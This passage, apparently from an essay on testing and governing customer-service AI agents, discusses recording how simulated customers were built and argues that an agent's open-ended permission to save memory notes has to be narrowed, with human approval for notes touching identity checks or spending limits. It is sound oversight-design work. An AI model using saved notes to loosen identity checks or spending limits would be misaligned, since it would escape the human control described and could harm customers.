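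Simulated customers and tools also have no official equivalent of the simulation handbook. A company could voluntarily write one that records which model simulated the customer, how its behaviour compared with that of real customers, and which version of the agent produced each result.

The change plan is harder to copy. No set of tests could cover a permission like "The agent may save any note that helps it," because it allows every possible change. The company would have to narrow the permission first. It might let the agent save facts about products and delivery times but require a person to approve any note that affects identity checks or spending limits. The agent's software would have to enforce these restrictions.
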